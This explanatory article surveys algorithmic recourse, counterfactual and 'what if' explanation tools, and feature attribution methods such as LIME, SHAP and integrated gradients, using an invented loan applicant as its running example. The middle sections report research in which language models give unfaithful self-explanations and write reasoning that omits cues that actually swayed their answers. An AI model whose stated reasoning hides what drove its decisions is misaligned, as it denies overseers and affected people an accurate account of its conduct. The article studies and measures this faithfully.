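- **Each change corresponds to a clear action.** "Earn £8,000 more" could mean working longer hours or finding a new job. A new job would also reset the applicant's length of employment, which many lenders consider.
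- **The training data show how changes compare.** Dividing a rise in income by the spread of past applicants' incomes relies on this.
- **The features matter only for this decision.** Selling a car to pay off debt would raise the score, but the applicant may need the car to get to work.
- **More of a good thing never hurts.** The lender's formula always rewards extra income, but a neural network might approve someone at £38,000 and refuse them at £45,000.
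- **There are only two outcomes.** If the lender offered better interest rates for higher scores, an applicant who only just reached the threshold might get an expensive loan.

The lender could give better advice if it knew more about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, because advice meant to respect people's autonomy may require asking them intrusive questions. Without that information, the lender decides which changes to suggest and so has considerable power over what applicants do next.

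### Unequal costs

Two people with the same score may need different amounts of effort to get a loan. Earning an extra £8,000 a year takes about ten more hours of work a week at £15 an hour, but about five at £30 an hour.

Ustun and colleagues compared groups by measuring the difficulty of recourse in percentiles. A difficulty of 0.25 means a person must move at least 25 percentiles on some feature, for example from the 40th percentile of income to the 65th. They trained one credit model on people of all ages and another on the same data without anyone under 35, then set both to approve 10% of people. For young adults, the median difficulty was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second. The difference was smaller for other age groups. A lender with few young borrowers in its data could therefore make recourse much harder for young applicants without intending to.

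Leaving out a sensitive feature does not guarantee that recourse will be equally difficult for different groups. Ustun and colleagues trained a model on German credit data without using sex. The difficulty of recourse still differed between men and women with similar predicted risks and the same actual outcomes.

*Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) uses causal recourse, which accounts for side effects, to calculate what each person would have to do to reach a given outcome. But all such comparisons depend on how researchers measure effort. If they used percentiles, the two workers' pay rises would count as equal if both started from the same income, even though one has to work twice as many extra hours.

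### Why recourse matters and where it stops

Ustun and colleagues argue that models should provide recourse in lending, hiring and the allocation of social services, because people should have some control over decisions that affect their lives. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes two philosophical arguments for recourse. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argue that people can plan their lives only if institutions are reasonably predictable and let them correct bad outcomes. Someone who hopes to buy a home in three years needs to know what will qualify them for a loan, and that it will still do so when they apply.

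Emily Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien start from the capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they have a real opportunity to do and be. On this view, recourse is valuable when it gives people real options, so the advice should be practical enough to follow and varied enough to suit different priorities.

Both arguments support advice that people can use and rely on, even if it leaves the lender less flexibility. But *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) points out that recourse assumes the original decision was correct. Contestability starts from the possibility that it was wrong. If the missed payment on an applicant's record was someone else's, the applicant should already have the loan. Advice to earn another £8,000 would make them work to compensate for the lender's mistake.

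## Systems that answer "what if" questions

A lender's refusal letter can state that an income of £38,000 would have led to approval, but the applicant may want to ask something else, such as "What if I cleared my debt?" Software can answer by changing the debt from £10,000 to zero in a copy of the application and rerunning the lender's model. The score is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, so the lender would still refuse.

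If a large language model assessed the applications, an applicant could ask it whether clearing a debt would change the decision, and it might reply, "Yes, clearing your debt would probably be enough." Unless a program had rerun the assessment with the debt cleared, that reply would only be generated text and could be wrong about what the model would decide. An answer based on a rerun may look the same, so it matters how the system produced the answer.

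### Changing a case and running the model again

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's tool of the same name, which reruns a model without needing access to its internal workings. The user loads a trained model and some data, picks a case, edits a value and runs the model again. The tool then shows the new score and how much it has changed.

One demonstration of such a tool used a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. For a person with capital gains of $3,411, the score for a high income was 0.336. Changing the gains to $20,000 raised it to 0.991. The tool can also find the most similar person in the data who got the opposite prediction. That person was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains, which is surprising because increasing the first person's gains had raised the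 score.

A partial dependence plot shows why this happened. To draw one, the tool reruns the model at ten evenly spaced values of one feature and plots the scores. The network had learned to associate small capital gains with a low income and large gains with a high income, but it did not clearly associate zero gains with either. A single "what if" answer can therefore be a poor guide to the scores at other values. For the lender's applicant, a plot for debt would be a straight line that starts at 0.9 and falls as debt rises, showing at once that no repayment could be enough.

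Wexler and colleagues report that a researcher at a large technology company used the tool to discover a bug. The plot for one supposedly important feature was flat in every case, because the bug had been stopping the feature from reaching the model in everyday use, and nobody had noticed. They also describe students at MIT who trained a model on records of police stops in Boston to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person. In many cases, the closest counterfactual differed only in the date, the time and the officer involved. Because these comparisons test the students' model, they are only indirect evidence about the police whose decisions it imitated.

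Wexler and colleagues first hoped that journalists and activists would use the What-If Tool too, but it requires a trained model and a dataset, so most of its users turned out to be technical. Refused applicants can't use it because they have neither.

### Asking in ordinary language

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) presents Glass-Box, a voice assistant that lets people question a loan decision by speaking or typing. It uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The form of the question determines which computation the program runs, as the table shows for the invented lender's applicant.

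| Question | What the program does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Why?" | Finds a counterfactual that changes as few features as possible | Approved with an income of £38,000 |
| "Why, despite my income?" | Finds one that leaves income alone | Approved without the missed payment |
| "Why, given my debt?" | Finds one that changes debt | Approved with no debt and an income of £32,000 |
| "What if I cleared my debt?" | Runs the model on the changed application | Still refused, at 0.9 |

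If someone keeps asking "Why?", the system gives longer and longer counterfactuals until there are none left. To answer "Is the decision fair?", it searches for a counterfactual that changes a protected feature, such as age or sex, which the developers had to label by hand. Because the answers come from the same tree that makes the decisions, they are always true of the model.

Sokol and Flach collected informal comments from six experts at an AI conference and 11 visitors to a research festival. Many liked being able to steer the explanation towards what they wanted to know, but some found the voice so slow and unnatural that they switched to text. The most common worry was that they could not argue with the system or convince it that a decision was wrong. People also tended to assume that an explanation of one case applied to similar cases, which it may not. Because the participants were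 few and had all shown an interest in the device, their comments are more useful for improving the design than for judging whether it works.

Glass-Box recognises a few forms of question. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, designed a system that handles a much wider range. It would deal with the applicant's question in three steps:

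1. A language model translates the question into a command in a small programming language. In plain words, the command is "select this applicant, set debt to 0, predict".
2. The software runs the command on the loan model, which refuses the changed application.
3. The software inserts the result into a prewritten sentence, such as "For this applicant, with debt set to 0, the model predicts refusal."

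The applicant could then ask, "And if I also earned £2,000 more?" The software would retrieve the earlier command, add the new change and report an approval.

The language model only translates the question, so it can't invent the result, but it can still translate badly. If it turned "cleared my debt" into "reduce debt by £1,000", the software would correctly report the result of a change the applicant had not asked about. TalkToModel restricts the language model to valid commands, which guarantees that the command will run but not that it matches the question. The reply repeats the change, so an attentive user has a chance to notice the mistake.

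Slack and colleagues tested the translation step on reworded questions about three datasets. The best language model produced exactly the right command for 63.5% of questions about German credit, 66.4% about COMPAS and 76.8% about diabetes. It did much worse on commands whose structure was not in its training data, and got only 24.1% of these right for COMPAS. The models were small by current standards, so a newer one would probably do better.

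They also compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. Forty-five health workers and 13 machine learning professionals answered ten questions about a diabetes model, five with each system. The health workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 91.8% of those right, compared with 74.7% and 66.1% with the dashboard. This means they got about 79% of all the questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Participants also took about half as long per question with TalkToModel. Only seven of the 13 professionals said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, and one preferred to look at the data directly.

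This is good evidence that conversation helps people find out what a model does. The questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient, had definite answers, so the test did not measure whether people could judge if a prediction was right. It also did not involve patients asking about their own cases.

In some newer systems, the language model decides when to call a separate function that calculates a counterfactual. *SimXAI* (2026) describes one such function, which takes the case, the desired result and the number of suggestions to generate. If the language model also writes the reply, someone has to check that it matches the calculated counterfactual. Slack and colleagues used prewritten sentences for replies to avoid invented details.

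### Letting affected people test their own counterfactuals

An answer from a rerun is strong evidence about the model, as long as the software used the version that made the decision and changed only what the person asked about. An auditor with the saved model and the log entry can repeat the rerun. But the answer does not show that the decision was right, and it leaves out any side effects of actually paying off the debt.

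Huang and Grote propose giving affected people a limited number of such reruns. Otherwise, the decision-maker chooses which true counterfactual to disclose and can avoid the embarrassing ones. They discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill jobs after personality tests. An employer might truthfully tell an applicant in Behm's position that they would have got the job with a PhD. If applicants could choose the questions, they could ask whether they would have got the job with a better personality test result, or if they had been of another race.

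Limits on the number of questions are necessary partly because each answer reveals something about the model. Suppose the lender returns a score every time. The applicant, whose score is 0.6, asks about earning £1,000 more (0.65), having no missed payment (1.2) and having no debt (0.9). The differences give all three weights, which are 0.05 per £1,000 of income, −0.6 for the missed payment and −0.03 per £1,000 of debt (the 0.3 difference divided over £10,000 of debt). Anyone who guessed that the model was a weighted sum could copy it after three questions.

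Replies of "approve" or "refuse" reveal less, but someone can still combine them to estimate the income needed for approval. Each well-chosen question can halve the range of possible values, so five questions would narrow a £32,000 range to £1,000. Sokol and Flach point out that when the system is a decision tree, the explanation "had you been older than 25" reveals an exact threshold in the tree, and that with enough questions someone could reconstruct the whole tree, then copy it or game it. They suggest limiting questions from untrusted users, adding random noise to the numbers or using vaguer phrases such as "slightly older".

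Huang and Grote argue for limiting the number of questions because people could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Techniques that protect privacy work only with such a limit. They treat gaming as a separate drawback of telling people more about a model, and worry that already privileged people would be best placed to take advantage. They don't suggest a specific limit, and would weigh privacy against usefulness according to what is at stake. A limit for each person also wouldn't stop applicants from pooling their answers.

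People who can ask only a few questions have to choose them well. Huang and Grote compare them to patients with unexplained headaches, who know their own habits but not which ones a doctor would find relevant. They suggest expanding model cards to list the features that matter most on average, and providing case workers who know the model and previous disputes. A case worker might advise the lender's applicant to ask about the missed payment first, because it may be a mistake and removing it would reverse the decision. Case workers would help people who lack expertise, but they would make the proposal much more expensive than sending automatic letters.

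### What language models get wrong about themselves

When a language model says how a change to its input would change its answer, researchers test the claim by giving it the changed input in a new conversation, where its earlier answer can't influence the result. An early study of this kind, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that the accuracy of such explanations depended heavily on the model and the task, and concluded that people cannot generally trust them.

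In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to give counterfactuals for their own predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had only two to four features. The researchers obtained each model's prediction for every combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they could check whether a counterfactual changed the prediction and how close it was to the smallest change that would.

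When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one that changed far more than necessary. All the counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 were valid, but when the task was to change a house's details so that o3 would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers described the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the counterfactuals made the smallest possible change.

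The researchers then asked the models for the smallest change that would work. On the income task, the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 36%, mostly because the changes were too small. Across all tasks, 14.9% of the answers were now exactly right. In the lender example, this was like going from telling the applicant to earn £200,000, which is true but useless, to telling them to earn £31,000, which would lead to another refusal.

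Poor arithmetic does not explain the failures, since o3 always picked the closest of four options when asked to compare distances. Randomness does not explain them either, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3's invalid counterfactuals on the income task failed in all 50 rewordings of the task. In 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's written reasoning, the text referred to some outside model and never addressed how DeepSeek itself would respond. Instructions to predict its own answers barely helped, raising the share of valid counterfactuals on the house-price task from 21.4% to 23.3%.

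All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the tasks were much simpler than most real decisions, and the researchers expected worse results with more features.

### Counterfactual simulatability

Most explanations from language models are not counterfactuals. A model might write, "I refused this application mainly because of the missed payment." Researchers test such statements for counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to changed inputs. The missed-payment explanation suggests that the applicant would get the loan without the missed payment, which is correct under the lender's formula. "I refused because of the debt" would lead many readers to predict, wrongly, that clearing the debt would be enough to get the loan.

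*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the test in two phases. A predictor, who may be a person or another language model, first sees the original input x, the model's answer y and the changed input x′, and guesses the model's new answer. The predictor then guesses again with the explanation e:

- without the explanation: guess₁ = P(x, y, x′)
- with the explanation: guess₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

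The researchers run the model on x′ to see which guesses were right. The comparison matters because a predictor can often guess well without any explanation.

The test does not measure whether the model's reasons are good. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor rule, but a model that stated it accurately would be easy to predict. A good result also doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful, which is true of any test based on predictions.

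Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the test to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They used 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in only a few features, and five other language models made the predictions. The main measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

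gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 30%, because they added 9 of the 30 possible percentage points. Every model's explanations helped on average, but the gains were only 11% to 37%. Results were similar when predictors read the models' written reasoning instead of explanations for users. Some of the gap to 100% was unavoidable because a model can give different answers to the same question. Even allowing for this, a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of 78% for one model, whose actual gain was 36%.

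Despite the average gains, 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations were least helpful for moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, and most helpful for predicting diabetes, at 43%.

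These predictors were language models, which may read explanations differently from people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also ran the two phases with human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

A language model could explain itself well just by giving a reason that any informed outsider might suggest. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family (such as Claude instead of GPT) that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers concluded that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

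Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict their own and each other's behaviour, using the results of experiments on both. Each model predicted the other as well as that model predicted itself. This study compared yes-or-no predictions after training, while the other compared free-form explanations from larger models without special training. The question is still open, but even the positive result suggests that a model's special knowledge of itself adds little.

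Karvonen and colleagues got their training data by having one language model run experiments on another. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The investigating model tested whether the names "max" and "min" caused the error by changing them to "a" and "b", and Gemma then made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. Each investigation cost about $1–2. Repeating every test in this way also deals with a problem described in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). A single run of a language model can't show whether an explanation is faithful, because both the answer and the explanation may change on the next run.

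### Whether written reasoning mentions what influenced the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often read this text as a record of how the model reached its decision. One test of that record is to plant a cue in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If removing the cue changes the answer, the cue influenced the model and should appear in its reasoning if that reasoning is faithful. A lender might find that a language model's decisions followed a branch manager's opinion in the file, while the model wrote only about income and debt in its reasoning.

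Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to do better on this test. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a question with a cue and on the same question without it.
2. Have a second language model read the reasoning from the version with the cue and predict the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence correctly.
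4. Train the model to produce reasoning that leads to correct predictions and to avoid reasoning that doesn't.

The second model's score is the square root of the product of two rates: how often it detected a cue that had changed the answer, and how often it correctly found that a cue had made no difference. A model therefore can't score well by reporting that every cue changed the answer. Training raised the score by about 35 points on a 100-point scale. The models learned to report a cue's influence, not to resist it, so a trained model might still defer to the professor.

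The improvement did not extend to cues that argued against an answer. When Hase and Potts used the method with a wider range of changed questions, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely, training improved predictions by only two points. Success with planted cues is therefore weak evidence that a model's reasoning will show other influences. Karvonen and colleagues found examples in ordinary use where the written reasoning did not show what had driven the answer. Mayne and colleagues note that planted cues sway the latest models less easily, so tests that rely on them may also become less informative as models improve.

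### Training on a wider range of behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of their experiments instead of planted cues. Given a conversation and a proposed edit, each model had to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. After training, their predictions were much better, including on planted cues and on conversations from a source not used in training. The models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger outside model that could only read the conversation.

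Free-form explanations were harder to improve. After training on them, a large Qwen model's accuracy at stating whether a planted cue had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but a small Qwen model did not improve. For other behaviour, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often false.

As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone who can run a model doesn't need to ask it how it would respond to a particular change. If a language model's answer to the applicant is that clearing the debt would be enough, the lender can test this with a few reruns before putting it in a letter. A free-form explanation can still be useful because it may include a cause nobody had thought to test. An applicant with only three questions could use one of them to check that cause.

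## Attributing an output to inputs and training examples

A feature attribution method divides a model's output among its input features, giving each a number for how much it contributed. A lender can turn these numbers into a list of the main reasons for refusing a loan, and engineers can use them to look for features that a model should not be relying on. Related methods attribute an output to the examples the model was trained on.

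The applicant's score of 0.6 is 0.74 below the average applicant's 1.34. For the lender's formula, dividing up this gap takes one multiplication per feature:

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £40,000 | 0.05 × (30 − 40) | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 × (1 − 0.5) | −0.3 |
| Debt | £10,000 | £12,000 | −0.03 × (10 − 12) | +0.06 |
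| **Total** | | | | **−0.74** |

Debt lowers the score, but its attribution for this applicant is +0.06 because they owe less than average. Someone who took this to mean that debt helps might borrow more, and each extra £1,000 would lower their score by 0.03.

The method compares the applicant with a baseline, which here is the average applicant. If the lender instead used its average approved customer, who earns £45,000, has no missed payments and owes £8,000, the contributions would be −0.75 for income, −0.6 for missed payments and −0.06 for debt, so debt would now count against the applicant. If the baseline were zero for every feature, income would contribute +1.5 and become the main point in the applicant's favour. All three sets of numbers are correct, and a lender that wanted to mislead people could pick the most convenient one.

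### LIME

A neural network has no single weight for income, so a program has to estimate how income affects its output. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one case:

1. Make many altered copies of the input. For text, the program deletes random words. For a loan application, it can vary the income, missed payments and debt.
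2. Run the network on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original: π = exp(−D²/σ²). If σ is 1, a copy at a distance of 1 gets a weight of 0.37, and one at a distance of 2 gets 0.02.
4. Fit a weighted sum with only a few features to the recorded outputs, so that it matches the closest copies best.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

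Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the network, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a simplified description of it, such as a list of the words that remain. Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short. LIME would return the weights 0.05, −0.6 and −0.03 if applied to the lender's formula with no penalty. Each weight is the effect of adding one unit of a feature, whereas the contributions in the table compare the applicant with someone else.

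The answer depends on σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. For example, a network's score might rise by 0.05 per £1,000 of income up to £35,000 and then stay flat. For someone who earns £30,000, a narrow neighbourhood gives a weight of 0.05. If the program counted incomes of £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £50,000 equally, the best straight line would give a weight of 0.0325. The copies are also random, so two runs can give different results. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

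Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no weighted sum that fits if the network is highly non-linear even close to the original case. Their simplified descriptions of an input can also leave out the feature the network responds to. For example, a network that labels sepia photos "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, so greying out patches one by one won't reveal the reason for the label.

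LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not trained on. The classifier relied partly on the word "Posting", from the message headers. This word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy figure did not show that the classifier would fail on text from anywhere else.

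### Shapley values and SHAP

When features interact, their contributions depend on the order in which they are considered. Suppose the lender subtracts a further 0.4 from the score of anyone who earns less than £35,000 and has also missed a payment. The applicant's score falls to 0.2. If we start from the average applicant and change income first, income accounts for −0.5 and the missed payment for −0.7, because the missed payment triggers the extra penalty. In the opposite order, the missed payment accounts for −0.3 and income for −0.9.

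In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem, how to share out what a group of players earn together. His solution averages each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. For the applicant, this gives −0.7 for income and −0.5 for the missed payment, which splits the extra penalty equally. The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

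M is the number of features. S is a set of features that the program has already added, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are known. The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Three features can be added in six orders. Income comes first in two, last in two, and second in the other two, once after missed payments and once after debt.

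Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Shapley values to models under the name SHAP. They proved that, among methods that express an output as a sum of feature contributions, only SHAP has all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means that the contributions and the average output add up to the actual output. Missingness means that a feature missing from the input gets a contribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to the output in every combination of features, its contribution does not fall.

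Twenty features can form more than a million sets, so programs usually estimate Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure produces these values if it uses a particular formula to weight the altered copies. LIME's own weights don't produce them, and its contributions may not sum to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output.

The theorem does not define what it means for a feature to be unknown. One option is to fill in incomes from random applicants, which can create people unlike anyone in the data, such as someone with a very low income and an enormous mortgage. Another is to use only the incomes of people whose other details match. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two options generally give different Shapley values unless the features are independent. The second can also give credit to a feature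 the model does not use, if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

### Integrated gradients

A program can quickly calculate a neural network's gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. But the gradient can be zero for an input that matters. In the network whose score stops rising at an income of £35,000, the gradient for income is zero for someone who earns £40,000, even though income added 1.75 to their score.

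Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, gives feature i the contribution

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network, x is the input, x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline income of zero, the gradient is 0.05 for the first seven-eighths of the path to £40,000 and zero after that. The average is 0.04375, and multiplying it by 40 gives 1.75. In practice, a program takes the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the path. The contributions always add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture.

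On the lender's formula, integrated gradients and SHAP both give the numbers in the table, because the gradients are constant. The two methods can differ on other models. Suppose a lender calculates one limit from income and another from savings, and offers the smaller. An applicant with an income limit of £10,000 and a savings limit of £30,000 is offered £10,000. SHAP gives each limit half the credit, because neither can raise the offer from zero without the other. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to income, because the income limit is the smaller one all along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss the same calculation in abstract form, say that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

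They also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to treat interchangeable features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give four sets of conditions that only this method satisfies. A mathematical proof can therefore justify a method only to people who accept the conditions it assumes.

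### Saliency maps that survive a scrambled network

Attributions for images usually appear as saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly affected the output. A map that convincingly highlights a bird may only be tracing the bird's outline in the photo, regardless of how the network works. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

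One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output back to input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Another trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the answers, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

Maps of plain gradients changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the network's last image-processing layer. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and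 negative contributions changed almost at once.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended some of the failed methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They proved that a map of pure noise would do very well in such a test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also noted that the early layers keep their training while the test scrambles the later ones. If those early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake should stay unimportant in an accurate map. In a different test, which blurs the regions that a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's score falls, guided backpropagation clearly beat integrated gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation also did as well as plain gradients in the original kind of test on redesigned tasks.

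These are good reasons not to rank methods by their results in the sanity checks. But they don't fully justify using a map that stays the same when all the weights are randomized, because randomizing them all also erases the early layers' training. Such a map is useless for debugging a particular network, however well it does on other tasks.

### Methods that disagree

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had seen them contradict one another. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy was a reason to refuse according to one method and a reason to approve according to another.

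Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a network trained on COMPAS data about defendants, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For images, agreement depended on the unit of comparison. LIME and SHAP, which work on patches of an image, shared 95% of their top patches, while two gradient methods that work on single pixels had almost no correlation.

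In a follow-up study, about two dozen researchers and data scientists saw pairs of conflicting attributions and chose which to rely on. In 86% of their answers, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Sarpong and Commey defend attribution by arguing that many of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. For the lender's formula, two different rankings are both correct. Plain gradients rank missed payments first, since one more lowers the score by 0.6 and an extra £1,000 of income raises it by only 0.05. SHAP ranks income first, because it compares this applicant with the average, and their below-average income lowers the score more than their missed payments do. Sarpong and Commey therefore want anyone who publishes attributions to state the baseline, how the method treats unknown features and the other choices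 behind the results.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, treat the same fact as a flaw. They compare attributions to statistics such as averages, which summarise something complicated and are useful only if people know what they mean. A counterfactual explanation answers a clear question, but "Which features were important?" has no clear meaning, so people choose a method without knowing which question it answers. The lender could avoid this by writing "your income was £10,000 below average, which lowered your score by 0.5" instead of "income was the most important factor".

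Another response is to train models so that attribution methods agree more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This would make the explanations more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions can be no better than guessing for predicting what a model would do if a feature changed. People often use them this way, for example by taking a negative number for income to mean that more income would help.

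Two networks could both give 1.5 points for an income of £30,000 and 2 points for £40,000. The applicant, who earns £30,000, would then get an income contribution of −0.5 from both when compared with someone who earns £40,000. But the points might rise steadily between the two incomes in the first network and fall to 1.4 at £32,000 before rising in the second. A £2,000 pay rise would help the applicant with the first network and hurt them with the second, and the contribution of −0.5 doesn't show which would happen.

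The theorem generalises this example. It covers every method that is complete, meaning that contributions add up to the gap from the baseline, and linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both. Choose any contribution for a feature and any behaviour near the person's actual value, and some network has both. So if someone uses contributions to decide whether a network's output is rising or falling, then

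(lowest success rate on rising networks) + (lowest success rate on falling networks) ≤ 1

which a coin toss also achieves.

The theorem applies only to models flexible enough that their output can curve between the applicant and the baseline, such as neural networks. It doesn't apply to the lender's formula, where dividing −0.5 by the £10,000 difference in income recovers the weight of 0.05 per £1,000. Even there, a contribution of zero does not mean that a feature has no effect. An applicant with exactly £12,000 of debt would get zero for debt, although the debt takes 0.36 off their score. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise an analysis of clinical trials for treating Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

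Ordinary networks may behave better than a worst-case theorem suggests, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, perhaps because the networks trained on them were simple, but no method did well on images.

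They propose running the model again. One rerun with £32,000 as an input would distinguish the two networks in the example, but broader questions need more runs. For a model whose output can't change too quickly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to small changes in ten pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

SHAP was designed to compare a case with a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues tested it on a different task, so their results arguably don't show a flaw in the method itself. They still count against many of the ways it is used. For example, an applicant who receives "income: −0.5" will probably treat it as advice to earn more.

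### Newer evidence on what attributions reveal

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues asked how much a reader can learn about a model's other decisions from an attribution. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other cases that the original output alone allows. They proved that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Two such trees can give an applicant the same output and the same attributions but give different outputs for everyone else, except a few people who share one of the applicant's exact values.

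SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. A tree with at most three questions in a row has at most eight different outputs, so the attributions for one person restrict its possible outputs for others. Günther and colleagues proved similar results for gradients and for counterfactuals that are not guaranteed to be the closest. They conclude that an explanation of one case needs extra information about how simple or stable the model is. For example, a lender could add that its score never changes by more than 0.1 when income changes by £1,000.

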